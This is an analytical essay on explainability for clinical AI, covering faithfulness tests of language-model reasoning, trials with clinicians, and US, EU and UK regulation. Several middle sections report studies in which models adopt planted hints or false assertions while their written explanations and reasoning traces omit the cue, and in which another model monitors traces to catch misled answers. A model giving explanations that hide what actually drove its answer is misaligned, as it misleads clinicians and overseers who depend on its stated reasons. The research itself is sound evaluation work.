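Clinicians can read a written rationale without training, unlike a heat map or a SHAP chart. Suppose the sepsis flag came with a short explanation that the lactate is high, the blood pressure is falling, and the two together suggest septic shock. Any ward doctor could check the measurements against the chart and use her medical training to judge the conclusion.

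She cannot tell from these sentences whether the lactate and blood pressure led the language model to its answer. A night doctor may have typed "probable sepsis" in the notes, and the model may have repeated it and added reasons to fit. The medical argument would read the same either way. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) takes the term "plausible" from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who use it for an explanation that convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful to what the model did. Clinicians are good at judging whether medical prose is plausible, so they can easily forget to ask whether it is faithful.

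### Adding a hint to the question

To test faithfulness, researchers can record a model's answer to an exam question, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses six kinds of hint. One cites a Stanford professor, another is a statement that the model chose the option in an earlier conversation, and a third is a false answer key in the question's metadata.

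*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. When a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" pointed to a wrong option, the models chose it for 74% to 85% of the questions. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. Claude still chose the hinted option 80% of the time, so mentioning the hint more often did not make its answers more reliable.

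A patient's record would not contain a line like that, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat the line as an instruction. But records do contain other people's mistaken conclusions. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) tested something closer to this in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. They added one sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions, which either gave invented clinical evidence for a wrong option or only asserted that the option was right. They tested GPT-5.4 and two open models, R1-14B and the larger gpt-oss-120b.

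| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after invented evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Response did not mention the invented evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Response did not mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

The last two rows come from a subset of 1,153 questions and include responses that did not follow the misleading sentence. Bare assertions misled every model more often than invented evidence did, and the responses mentioned the assertions less often. For GPT-5.4, 61% of the responses that did not mention the assertion adopted the wrong answer.

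The sentence's effect depended heavily on its supposed source. It raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 percentage points when it cited an authority, 53 when it cited nobody, and 4 when it was attributed to the patient. This is worrying for hospitals, where doctors sometimes copy a mistaken diagnosis from one note to the next until it looks like established history.

Many current models write out their working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they respond to the user. The traces mentioned the misleading sentence 81% to 98% of the time, far more often than the responses did. But the companies with the most capable models withhold the full trace, so clinicians who use them have to rely on the less informative responses.

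Linzmayer and Elhadad also asked another language model to identify the misled answers. With guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of them from an open model's trace, with 5% false alarms. From the visible responses, it caught at most 32%. A clinician might catch more because she can examine the patient, but she would learn only that the answer was wrong, not what had produced it.

### When the reasoning does not mention the hint

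*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint test because an explanation that leaves out the hint may still describe steps that led to the answer. Similarly, a doctor who reads "probable sepsis" in the notes may look more closely at the lactate as a result, and can then honestly give the lactate as her reason.

Linzmayer and Elhadad's work partly supports this objection. They took 40 traces in which R1-14B had reached the wrong answer without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each trace at various points, placed the first part after the same question with the misleading sentence removed, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any remaining tendency towards the wrong answer had to come from the reasoning already written. In the typical trace, the model became as likely as not to give the wrong answer once it was given about a third of the trace if the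 misleading sentence had contained invented evidence, and almost three-quarters if it had contained only an assertion.

The written steps helped produce these answers, but a reader could not have learned from them why the reasoning favored those answers. This omission matters to a clinician even if researchers call such reasoning faithful, because she needs to know that the diagnosis came from somebody's note.

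Other tests remove information instead of adding it. Afolabi and colleagues had the models quote a phrase from the question in each step of their reasoning. They then blacked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of removals changed the answer, which the researchers see as a sign that many of the stated reasons did not determine the models' answers.

That conclusion is too strong, because clinicians often have more evidence than they need to make a diagnosis. One of the questions describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which all point to Chediak–Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. A specialist would probably make the same diagnosis without knowing about the silver hair, though when she does know about it, it may well be one of her reasons. SHAP was designed to deal with this problem.

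In Afolabi and colleagues' study, all three models became slightly less accurate after steps were removed, so more answers must have got worse than better. They report that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, but they compared the share of removals that corrected a wrong answer with the share that spoiled a right one, and GPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct.

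*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested several models on 150 medical exam questions and found that the reasoning behind correct answers was often less faithful than the reasoning behind incorrect ones. Spare evidence may also help to explain this result. If a question is easy because several findings point to the same disease, removing any one of them will rarely change the answer. The study also found that a model can give the same answer repeatedly, or agree with other models, while the reasoning differs. A clinician therefore cannot treat agreement between models as a sign that their stated reasons are the real ones.

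### Predicting the model's next answer

A clinician may care less about what caused one answer than about what the model will do with her next patient. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested whether written reasoning helps with this. An observer sees a model's answer about one person, such as whether a patient has diabetes, and has to predict its answer about a similar person. If the observer is right in a share $a_{\text{no}}$ of cases without the reasoning and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with it, the gain is

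$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

An observer who improves from 70% to 79% has achieved 30% of the possible improvement. By this measure, the gains for three small open models were between 30% and 38%. The models sometimes gave different answers to the same question, so even a perfect observer could have gained only 64% to 73%. The reasoning therefore provided about half of the achievable gain.

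Written reasoning was misleading in the cases that matter most for oversight, where the model's answer changed from one person to the next. In those cases, observers that had read the reasoning were 2 to 3 points less accurate at predicting the model's answer than observers that had not. After reading the reasons for the first answer, they probably predicted the same answer again. The observers were also language models, so clinicians might do better or worse.

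The same study shows that a model's behaviour can change while its written reasoning stays the same. One model predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for 1% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. Lewis-Lim and colleagues then trained it to write shorter reasoning, as companies do to save money. One version predicted diabetes about half the time for patients with slightly raised glucose and a quarter of the time for those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented slightly raised glucose as the main risk, so a doctor who had learned the old rule from the model's explanations would have noticed no change in them. The gain from reading the reasoning fell from 77% to 12%.

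### Written rationales in the skin study

In their skin study (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026), Xu and colleagues gave some members of the public and some primary care doctors a written rationale with each prediction. The rationale was the only one of the four displays that used a language model (GPT-4V).

A separate image model made the diagnoses, and the researchers sent each one to GPT-4V with the photograph and an instruction to explain the reason for it, whether or not it was right. GPT-4V had no access to the image model's calculation, so it could write a sound argument for the diagnosis but could not report how the image model had reached it. The researchers also told GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of, which left no room for evidence against the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of their instructions may have made the rationales sound more confident.

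Among the public, who judged whether moles were cancerous, the rationales had the largest effects of any display.

| What participants saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Prediction and written rationale | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Compared with the prediction alone, the rationale raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, rationales improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The AI was right 83% of the time, so people who saw rationales did best overall, even though they were also the most easily misled when it was wrong.

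In one case, the image model labelled a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma. The rationale was that one half did not match the other, a standard warning sign that can also appear in harmless moles. Poor rationales were persuasive too. When the AI was right but dermatologists had rated its explanation as low in quality, rationales still raised accuracy by about 12 points more than heat maps did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

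DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that rationales raised the accuracy of the doctors' first diagnoses by about 8 points less than predictions alone did. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21 points worse with rationales to 4 points better, so the rationales may have done no harm.

Xu told Zewe that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and so catches a bad explanation. That is a reasonable account of how experts work, but the study cannot show that these doctors caught bad explanations, because they were so rarely right without AI. Their accuracy roughly tripled with AI advice, so many of them must have replaced their own diagnosis with the AI's.

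More promisingly, doctors' confidence was more closely related to their accuracy when they saw written rationales. The correlation was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI, and the benefit remained when the AI was wrong. Doctors may have compared the features in the text with the photograph and become less sure when they did not match. However, only about 38 doctors saw rationales, and this was one of many comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated.

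Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, although the order made no detectable difference to final accuracy. Their main evidence is that, among doctors given written rationales, the share who were "deferential" was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's advice first. Each group had about 19 doctors, so the difference is three or four people.

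### Trials of physicians working with language models

In the skin study, the language model only wrote the reasons. In other trials, physicians used one as an assistant that supplied both the answer and the argument. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as sources of second opinions, summarises several of these trials. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians who used GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care than those with conventional resources, but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI improved physicians' diagnoses both as a first opinion and as a second opinion.

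Neither trial found that physicians with the AI clearly outperformed the AI alone. Physicians who could reliably tell its good arguments from its bad ones should have beaten it by keeping its right answers and correcting some of its wrong ones. They may have corrected some errors but also rejected sound advice, though the overall scores cannot show whether they did. Reviews published in 2026 also find that language models help clinicians on average, but the benefit varies widely and many of the studies have a substantial risk of bias.

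Explanations can also lead physicians to agree without good reason. Umerenkov and colleagues found that physicians agreed more often with a suggested diagnosis when a language model had explained it, although a fair number of the explanations contained errors. Medical errors in text are the kind physicians are best placed to notice, so this finding is a reason not to assume that they will check everything they can.

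### Turning SHAP values into prose

Some developers use a language model to translate another model's SHAP values into sentences. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, did this for models that predict whether intensive care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. The language model received the SHAP values, the patient's measurements and notes, and a list of medical thresholds. One narrative says that high blood urea and low urine output suggest the heart and kidneys are failing together. It attributes the patient's low oxygen to fluid on the lungs and recommends more respiratory support.

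A second language model scored the narratives 0.79 out of 1 for helping clinicians make sense of a case, compared with 0.27 for a plain text version of the SHAP values. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call these scores "human-aligned", but no clinician took part. They plan to run an evaluation with clinicians next. The scoring criteria also included whether the explanation constructed an interpretive narrative, so a list of numbers was bound to score badly. The same model scored the two formats almost equally on faithfulness, at 0.76 and 0.75.

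Even if clinicians agreed with these scores, they would not necessarily understand the prediction model any better. The narrative contained facts from the patient's notes that the SHAP list lacked, so it could help a reader understand the patient without explaining the model. The instructions also prohibited the language model from mentioning SHAP, attribution or "internal mechanics". A clinician could finish the narrative without learning that its claims came from a statistical model's feature contributions, or what baseline those contributions were measured against.

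The prose can also encourage clinicians to read SHAP values causally, because it states a likely cause for the low oxygen and recommends a treatment. Both may be medically sound, but they come from the language model's general knowledge, not the prediction. To test whether prose helps, researchers could show some clinicians the chart and others the narrative, then ask both groups whether correcting the patient's oxygen would reduce the risk by the amount the model attributed to the low oxygen.

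Translation can also introduce errors. On average, the narratives gave the correct name, value and direction for 72% of the factors they should have covered. A smaller language model sometimes wrote that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the heart, when the patient was receiving neither. A nurse at the bedside would notice that mistake, but she would need the numbers to notice that the text had left out an important factor. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* describes a more careful check, which splits a narrative into single claims and verifies each one.

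Clinicians seem to prefer prose explanations. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 28 clinical experts explanations in several formats of a model that estimates the risk of psychosis from interview transcripts, and asked them to rate how interpretable each format was from 1 to 5.

| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of single words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with words coloured by influence | 2.50 |
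| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One influential sentence | 4.25 |
| Short narrative | 4.08 |
| Symptom chart with a narrative | 4.32 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing words with symptoms, which needed no prose. A single sentence selected by its SHAP values also did about as well as a narrative. Developers might therefore get most of the benefit by expressing the model's inputs in terms clinicians already use, without having a language model write a narrative. However, these results are self-ratings, and the experts were not tested on what the explanations meant.

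### Judging the argument and judging the process

Medical training prepares clinicians to judge whether a model's medical argument is sound, but finding out whether the argument reflects how the model reached its answer takes a different skill. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate language models' replies to 30 medical questions that people had posted online. The physicians rated some models as clearly more accurate and less likely to cause harm than others, while the laypeople rated them all similarly.

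Neither medical training nor training in AI enables a doctor to tell from the text alone whether a model's rationale is faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer, so researchers have to test faithfulness by changing something and observing the result. Training in AI can still teach doctors not to treat a fluent rationale as a report of how the model reached its answer.

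A clinician often does not need to know whether a model's written reasoning is how it reached its answer. If she is choosing a treatment and can check each step herself, a sound argument is enough, just as a student who guesses a diagnosis and then finds good reasons for it has still given her good reasons. She still has to look for evidence the argument leaves out, because a model that writes reasons to fit an answer may include only what supports it.

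How a model reached its answer matters when a doctor wants to count that answer as a second opinion. Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely diseases, and a referral letter names one of them. Such letters are right 70% of the time, as is the model when it uses only the patient's data. If the model independently agrees with the letter, the chance that they are right rises to about 84%. If it took its answer from the letter, the chance is still 70%. The rationale might cite the same symptoms and test results in both cases, so a doctor who found it convincing would be too confident if the model had copied the letter.

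Anyone deciding whether a hospital should keep using the model also needs to know about the process, in particular how often the model repeats colleagues' conclusions. They can find out by running it on many past records with and without those conclusions. A doctor can try a small version of this test by asking her question again without the letter's diagnosis. She would need to ask several times each way, because a language model may give different answers to the same question.

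## What laws and professional rules expect of the clinician

Laws and professional rules on clinical AI often rely on clinicians to catch its mistakes. American law exempts some software from regulation if a clinician can check its recommendations, and European law will require hospitals to assign competent people to oversee clinical AI. These laws depend on clinicians understanding what they are checking, but rarely require proof that they do.

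### Software that American law leaves to the professional

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients normally counts as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some clinical decision support software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's current guidance, lists the Act's four conditions for exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also be meant for "enabling such health care professional to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

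Congress wrote the competence assumption into law with this last condition. But the condition concerns only what the software is intended to do, so a developer can meet it without showing that clinicians review the basis of a recommendation, or that they would notice a bad recommendation if they did.

The FDA issued its current interpretation of the condition on 29 January 2026. It recommends that developers describe in plain language what information the software uses, how they built and validated the algorithm, and for which patients its performance is untested or variable. The output should show any missing or unexpected data for each patient. The FDA also thinks it helps clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the record to the criteria in a practice guideline.

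Much of this is the information about limits that Durán and Jongsma think clinicians need, and none of it requires a SHAP chart or any other particular kind of explanation. The agency's first two detailed examples are programs that apply practice guidelines or published clinical studies. A doctor who doubts one of their recommendations can read the guideline or the study. If a neural network produced the recommendation, she has nothing comparable to read, and a general description of how the developers trained the network would not tell her why it gave that answer.

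The FDA does not exempt software from regulation if it supports critical, time-sensitive decisions, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency adds that urgency makes automation bias worse. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems may therefore be exempt, but software that predicts heart problems within the next 24 hours would not be. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency previously excluded urgent uses under a different condition of the exemption, and it still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

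The agency is less strict about skill than about time. In its examples of exempt software, it describes the user as someone "expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the guidelines or studies. It says only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases". It also does not intend to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. A doctor who sees one antibiotic instead of a list has to think of the alternatives herself, so the agency is assuming a more competent user.

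The FDA regulates sepsis alerts as devices, so their makers have to show the agency that users can interpret the results. Oddly, makers of exempt software usually don't have to show this, even though their software is exempt because users can supposedly review the basis for its recommendations. The urgency of sepsis may justify stricter rules, but a doctor who misjudges exempt software's ranking of chemotherapy drugs could also do serious harm.

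Even a required test may show little. In its 2016 general guidance on testing how people use devices, the FDA advises including at least 15 people from each main group of users. Watson and colleagues tested that many nurses and providers. If 18% of all nurses would misread a screen, a random sample of 15 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. Such a test can reveal a common misreading, but it does not measure how often users catch a wrong output unless the developer includes wrong outputs.

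### What hospitals can find out about a model

A second set of American rules concerns how much developers disclose. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

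Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool, including who built and funded it, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and what its known risks are. People call this list a "model card", and the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared it to a nutrition label. A model card describes the tool as a whole but doesn't explain individual predictions. A hospital could use it to spot a problem, such as a sepsis model using doctors' orders as inputs, that an explanation for one patient might not reveal.

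ONC is now abolishing the requirement. The new rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the rule removes both the 31 facts and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules.

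The first of these reasons shows how little a duty to disclose can achieve by itself. Developers had to publish the facts, but nobody had to read them or show that they understood them. However, this reason is a weak argument for abolishing the cards. When ONC introduced the requirement, Healthcare Dive described it as giving access to "a limited set of identified users", so it is not surprising that few clinicians read the cards. A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards, and some pointed out that the real readers were the teams that buy software and monitor its safety.

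The federal rule against discrimination still requires hospitals and other covered providers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision support tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. ONC told clinicians in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) that the new disclosures could help them comply. From 28 December, providers will keep this duty, but developers will no longer have to give them the information. Many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's review, as Nonalgorithmic notes, so the agency may not have checked them.

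### What the EU AI Act requires

The main requirements of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems, which include medical devices that contain AI and need approval from an independent body. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into this group. The Act does not require an explanation of every output, though papers on explainable AI often claim that it does. The table sets out the five articles most relevant to clinicians.

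| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Developers and hospitals | Take measures to give staff "a sufficient level of AI literacy" |
| 13, transparency | Developers | Make the system clear enough for the hospital to interpret and use its output, and supply instructions |
| 14, human oversight | Developers | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
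| 26, duties of users | Hospitals | Assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" |
| 86, right to explanation | Hospitals | Explain certain decisions to the people they affect |

Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a general requirement for explanations. A high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, usually the hospital rather than the individual doctor. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A developer could therefore argue that a risk score complies without a list of reasons if the instructions explain what the score means, how accurate it is and when it is likely to fail.

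The Act states the competence assumption most clearly in Article 14. Developers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and "correctly interpret" its output. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or reverse the output. In the experiments, many clinicians lacked almost exactly these abilities.

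But "enable" is a weaker word than "ensure". The developer has to make correct interpretation possible and assess the oversight measures in the technical documentation. The Act doesn't expressly require the developer to test whether clinicians interpret the output correctly. An inspector could reasonably ask for such a test as evidence that the measures work, so what developers have to do in practice will depend largely on how strictly inspectors read the article.

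Article 26 requires hospitals to find competent overseers, but the Act does not define competence or set an examination. Article 4 is no stricter, since the European Commission has explained that it does not oblige employers to measure what their staff know about AI. The Commission's proposed amendment would have replaced the employers' duty with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage training. Even under the original wording, a hospital could send its doctors on a course and argue that it had complied, though some of them might still believe that a SHAP value shows the benefit of treatment.

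The right to an explanation in Article 86 belongs to patients, and it covers only decisions that are based on systems listed in the Act's Annex III and that significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful. The annex includes AI for emergency triage and for deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, but not medical devices in general. A patient whom an AI system put at the back of an emergency department queue might have this right, while a patient flagged for sepsis on a ward usually would not. Even to the first patient, the hospital would have to explain only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, not how the model calculated its output.

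Most of these duties do not apply yet, although Article 4 has applied since February 2025. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, and the rules for systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027. Most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply will be exempt unless their developers significantly change the design, so hospitals may use older tools for years without these protections. In December 2025, the Commission proposed changes to medical device law that would stop most of the Act's high-risk requirements from applying to medical devices directly.

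### Professional policies and the British position

In a policy adopted in June 2025, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, asked for more than either law requires. It wants clinical AI tools to provide explanations that physicians can access, interpret and act on. It also wants an independent body, such as a regulator or a medical society, to decide whether a tool is explainable, instead of relying on the developer's claims. The AMA does not want explanations to replace other evidence of safety and effectiveness, such as randomised trials.

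Taking the decision away from developers is an improvement, because many of them have tested their own explanations. However, the policy is not law, and it treats explainability mainly as a property of the tool. Whether someone can interpret an explanation also depends on the reader. A panel of experts might approve a SHAP chart that most physicians would misread, so the panel would need to test ordinary physicians to know whether the tool met the AMA's definition.

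In the UK, the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, holds them responsible for the decisions they make when using AI, but it sets no separate test of whether they understand the tools. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or monitor patients. In 2021, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published non-binding guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One principle is to focus on how well the clinician and the AI perform together, rather than on the model alone. To follow it, a developer would have to measure how often clinicians catch the model's mistakes.

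### What worried the regulators

The MHRA also brought regulators, clinicians and data scientists together for four workshops, described in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025). The group examined three models that predict heart attacks, using artificial records designed to resemble those of real British patients. The regulators wanted to know which inputs mattered most to each model overall, and preferred simpler models if they performed about as well. They showed little interest in why a model made its decision about a particular patient. Their main concern with such explanations was whether clinicians could use them safely and effectively.

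In two of the cases the clinicians saw, the neural network predicted a high risk of heart attack with 97% confidence, but it was wrong about one of the patients. The LIME explanation of the wrong prediction listed the patient's age, irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and earlier stroke, which the group considered clinically valid reasons. A doctor who checked each one against the record would have found nothing wrong, and the 97% confidence would have reassured her further. The clinicians also found the LIME charts hard to interpret, although the data scientists thought they were simple.

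The researchers then ran a pilot study with eight other clinicians, who received a short briefing on how to read the explanations. They diagnosed ten artificial patients, first alone and then with the neural network's prediction, its confidence and the explanations. The model was wrong about two of the ten. When the clinicians' diagnosis differed from the model's, they switched to the model's in five out of six cases. Their accuracy improved overall, but they followed the model when it wrongly rated a high-risk patient as low-risk, although most had recognised the danger at first.

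The regulators saw this as a sign of automation bias or poorly calibrated trust. It was one case among eight people, and no group saw the predictions without explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations made the mistake more likely. Alattal and colleagues report that the briefing helped the clinicians understand the outputs, but they do not describe a scored test of understanding. The regulators were still right to raise the concern. Alattal and colleagues recommend training clinicians in when to rely on AI and using it only to support their decisions, so clinicians would still have to catch its errors.

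### Who is liable for an error the clinician could not see

A doctor who follows wrong AI advice is not automatically liable for the harm. In a negligence case, a court typically asks whether she acted as a reasonably competent doctor would have in her position. In principle, this standard protects her if no competent doctor could have detected the error.

A doctor may find it harder to rely on this protection in practice. Suppose a model rates a patient's risk of sepsis as low, the doctor sends him home, and he dies. The model's explanation listed raised lactate as a factor increasing his risk, but several reassuring factors outweighed it. The family's lawyer can now argue that the doctor saw the warning sign on the screen and ignored it. The explanation could therefore expose her to more blame without making her any better at noticing the model's mistake. If she had instead overruled a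 correct prediction, the lawyer could ask why she trusted her own judgment over validated software.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of 34 publications, found a version of this dilemma among the arguments for explainable AI. In this version, clinicians may be liable for the faults of a system they cannot interpret, yet have no stated reasoning to refute if they want to reject its advice. Opponents reply that the AI's output is only one part of a clinician's assessment. The review largely agrees. It judges due diligence by the quality of the doctor's decision process, and compares using unexplained AI to using a clinical practice guideline.

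This reply works when the doctor has other evidence to weigh. With sepsis, she can examine the patient and repeat the blood tests. The reply works less well for a model that detects a disease before doctors can, such as the one for cachexia, because she may have no independent signs to check its output against. A guideline also comes with published reasons, which she can compare with her patient's case.

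Developers can shift more of the responsibility onto the clinician. American manufacturers can often defend themselves against a claim that they failed to warn a patient by showing that they adequately warned the doctor, known in law as a "learned intermediary". If a manufacturer instructs doctors to use their own judgement and never rely on the output alone, it can argue that a doctor who followed wrong advice ignored the warning. This defence assumes that the doctor was able to judge the advice, so it is harder to justify if the manufacturer has never tested whether doctors can.

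New EU product liability rules shift some of the burden to manufacturers. They cover software and apply to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. If a defect is likely but too technically complex for the patient to prove, the court can presume it. This makes it easier for patients to claim against the manufacturer, but courts still judge whether the doctor was negligent under each country's own law. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. A doctor who must oversee a model she cannot assess and has no power to switch off would fit that description.

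### The case for keeping a professional in charge

Regulators have good reasons to want a responsible professional anyway. A doctor knows things about her patient that the model does not, such as unrecorded symptoms or conditions missing from its training data. She can also notice that the record belongs to someone else, or that the patient does not want the recommended treatment. None of this requires her to understand the model. The model may also highlight something she would have missed, and Alattal and colleagues think AI tools are most effective when they complement practitioners in this way.

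A named professional also gives the patient someone to question or complain about. Medicine already has ways to train, license and discipline doctors, but a hospital cannot discipline an algorithm. Testing cannot remove every error, either. The AI Act describes human oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after developers have met its other requirements, so oversight is not meant to replace a safe model.

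Human review can make a large difference. WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, uses AI to help decide whether the programme will pay for certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. The reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not approved, even though the companies running the system earn part of their pay from savings on denials.

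These figures don't show that every approval by the reviewers was correct, and the AI may have been designed to leave doubtful requests to them. Their work also differed from that of a ward doctor responding to an alert. They could assess each request against the patient's records without knowing how the AI had reached its result, and reviewing requests was their job, while a ward doctor has to fit each review around her other patients.

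## Ways to oversee clinical AI that ask less of explanations

The clinicians who reviewed Medicare requests could overrule the AI without understanding it. Hospitals and developers could arrange other oversight that doesn't require clinicians to understand the AI, by helping them judge its advice better or by having someone better placed judge it instead.

### Training clinicians

Training is the obvious response when clinicians misread explanations. *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers* (Woods, Lyons and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI courses for health workers and students. Most courses included an introduction to AI. About half covered its limitations and risks, and a third covered safe use in practice and critical appraisal. Nearly half lasted less than a week.

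The evidence for most of these courses has the same gap as the evidence for explanations. Only six of the 27 studies tested knowledge or skills, while 21 recorded changes in attitudes, such as greater confidence. Two reported changes in what learners did at work, and none measured benefits to patients. The review's list of 15 kinds of outcome does not include catching wrong AI advice.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Stephenson, Daum and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer example, a 30-minute workshop for hospital residents. Residents put an imaginary patient's case to a language model and compared the answers, then learned to check a recommendation by rephrasing the question, looking up the model's claims in trusted sources, and asking whether the advice suited the patient. The share who felt confident appraising AI output rose from 60% before the workshop to 80% after it. The share who worried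 about inaccurate predictions also rose, from 70% to 89%, which suggests that the workshop did not simply make them trust AI more. But nobody tested whether they became better at spotting errors.

The workshop took little extra time because it replaced one journal club. By contrast, *Teaching Model Context Protocol, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and AI Agents* describes a hospital course of 56 hours over eight weeks, and few wards could spare their doctors for that long.

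*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six imaginary patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points.

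Wrong AI advice can therefore still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. The training may have helped, but the trial could not measure this because it had no untrained group for comparison. A hospital could test whether training helps at little cost by randomly choosing which staff take a course first, then testing everyone on cases with wrong AI advice before the rest take it.

### Testing explanations before release

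Makers of medical devices already use usability engineering to find dangerous misunderstandings. For example, they watch nurses set up an infusion pump, record the mistakes that could harm a patient, and redesign the pump. An AI developer could treat a misread explanation as the same kind of hazard. A test for the sepsis alert might have three parts.

| What clinicians do | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Say whether treating the low blood pressure would cut the patient's risk by the number shown | At least 88 of 100 answer correctly |
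| Decide whether to follow the alert for 20 patients, 5 of whom it is wrong about | Clinicians with explanations reject more wrong outputs than clinicians with only the output and accuracy figures, and no more right ones |
| Compare a sound model with one that relies on colleagues' orders, and say which the hospital should avoid | At least 88 of 100 choose correctly |

The figure of 88 comes from a target of 80% of all users answering correctly. If 88 of 100 clinicians answer correctly, the 95% confidence interval starts at about 80%. With the FDA's suggested minimum of 15 people in a group, even a perfect score would fail, because the interval would start at about 78%. Most current explanations would probably fail the third part, given that the prostate cancer clinicians tested by Vallon and colleagues chose between two models no better than chance.

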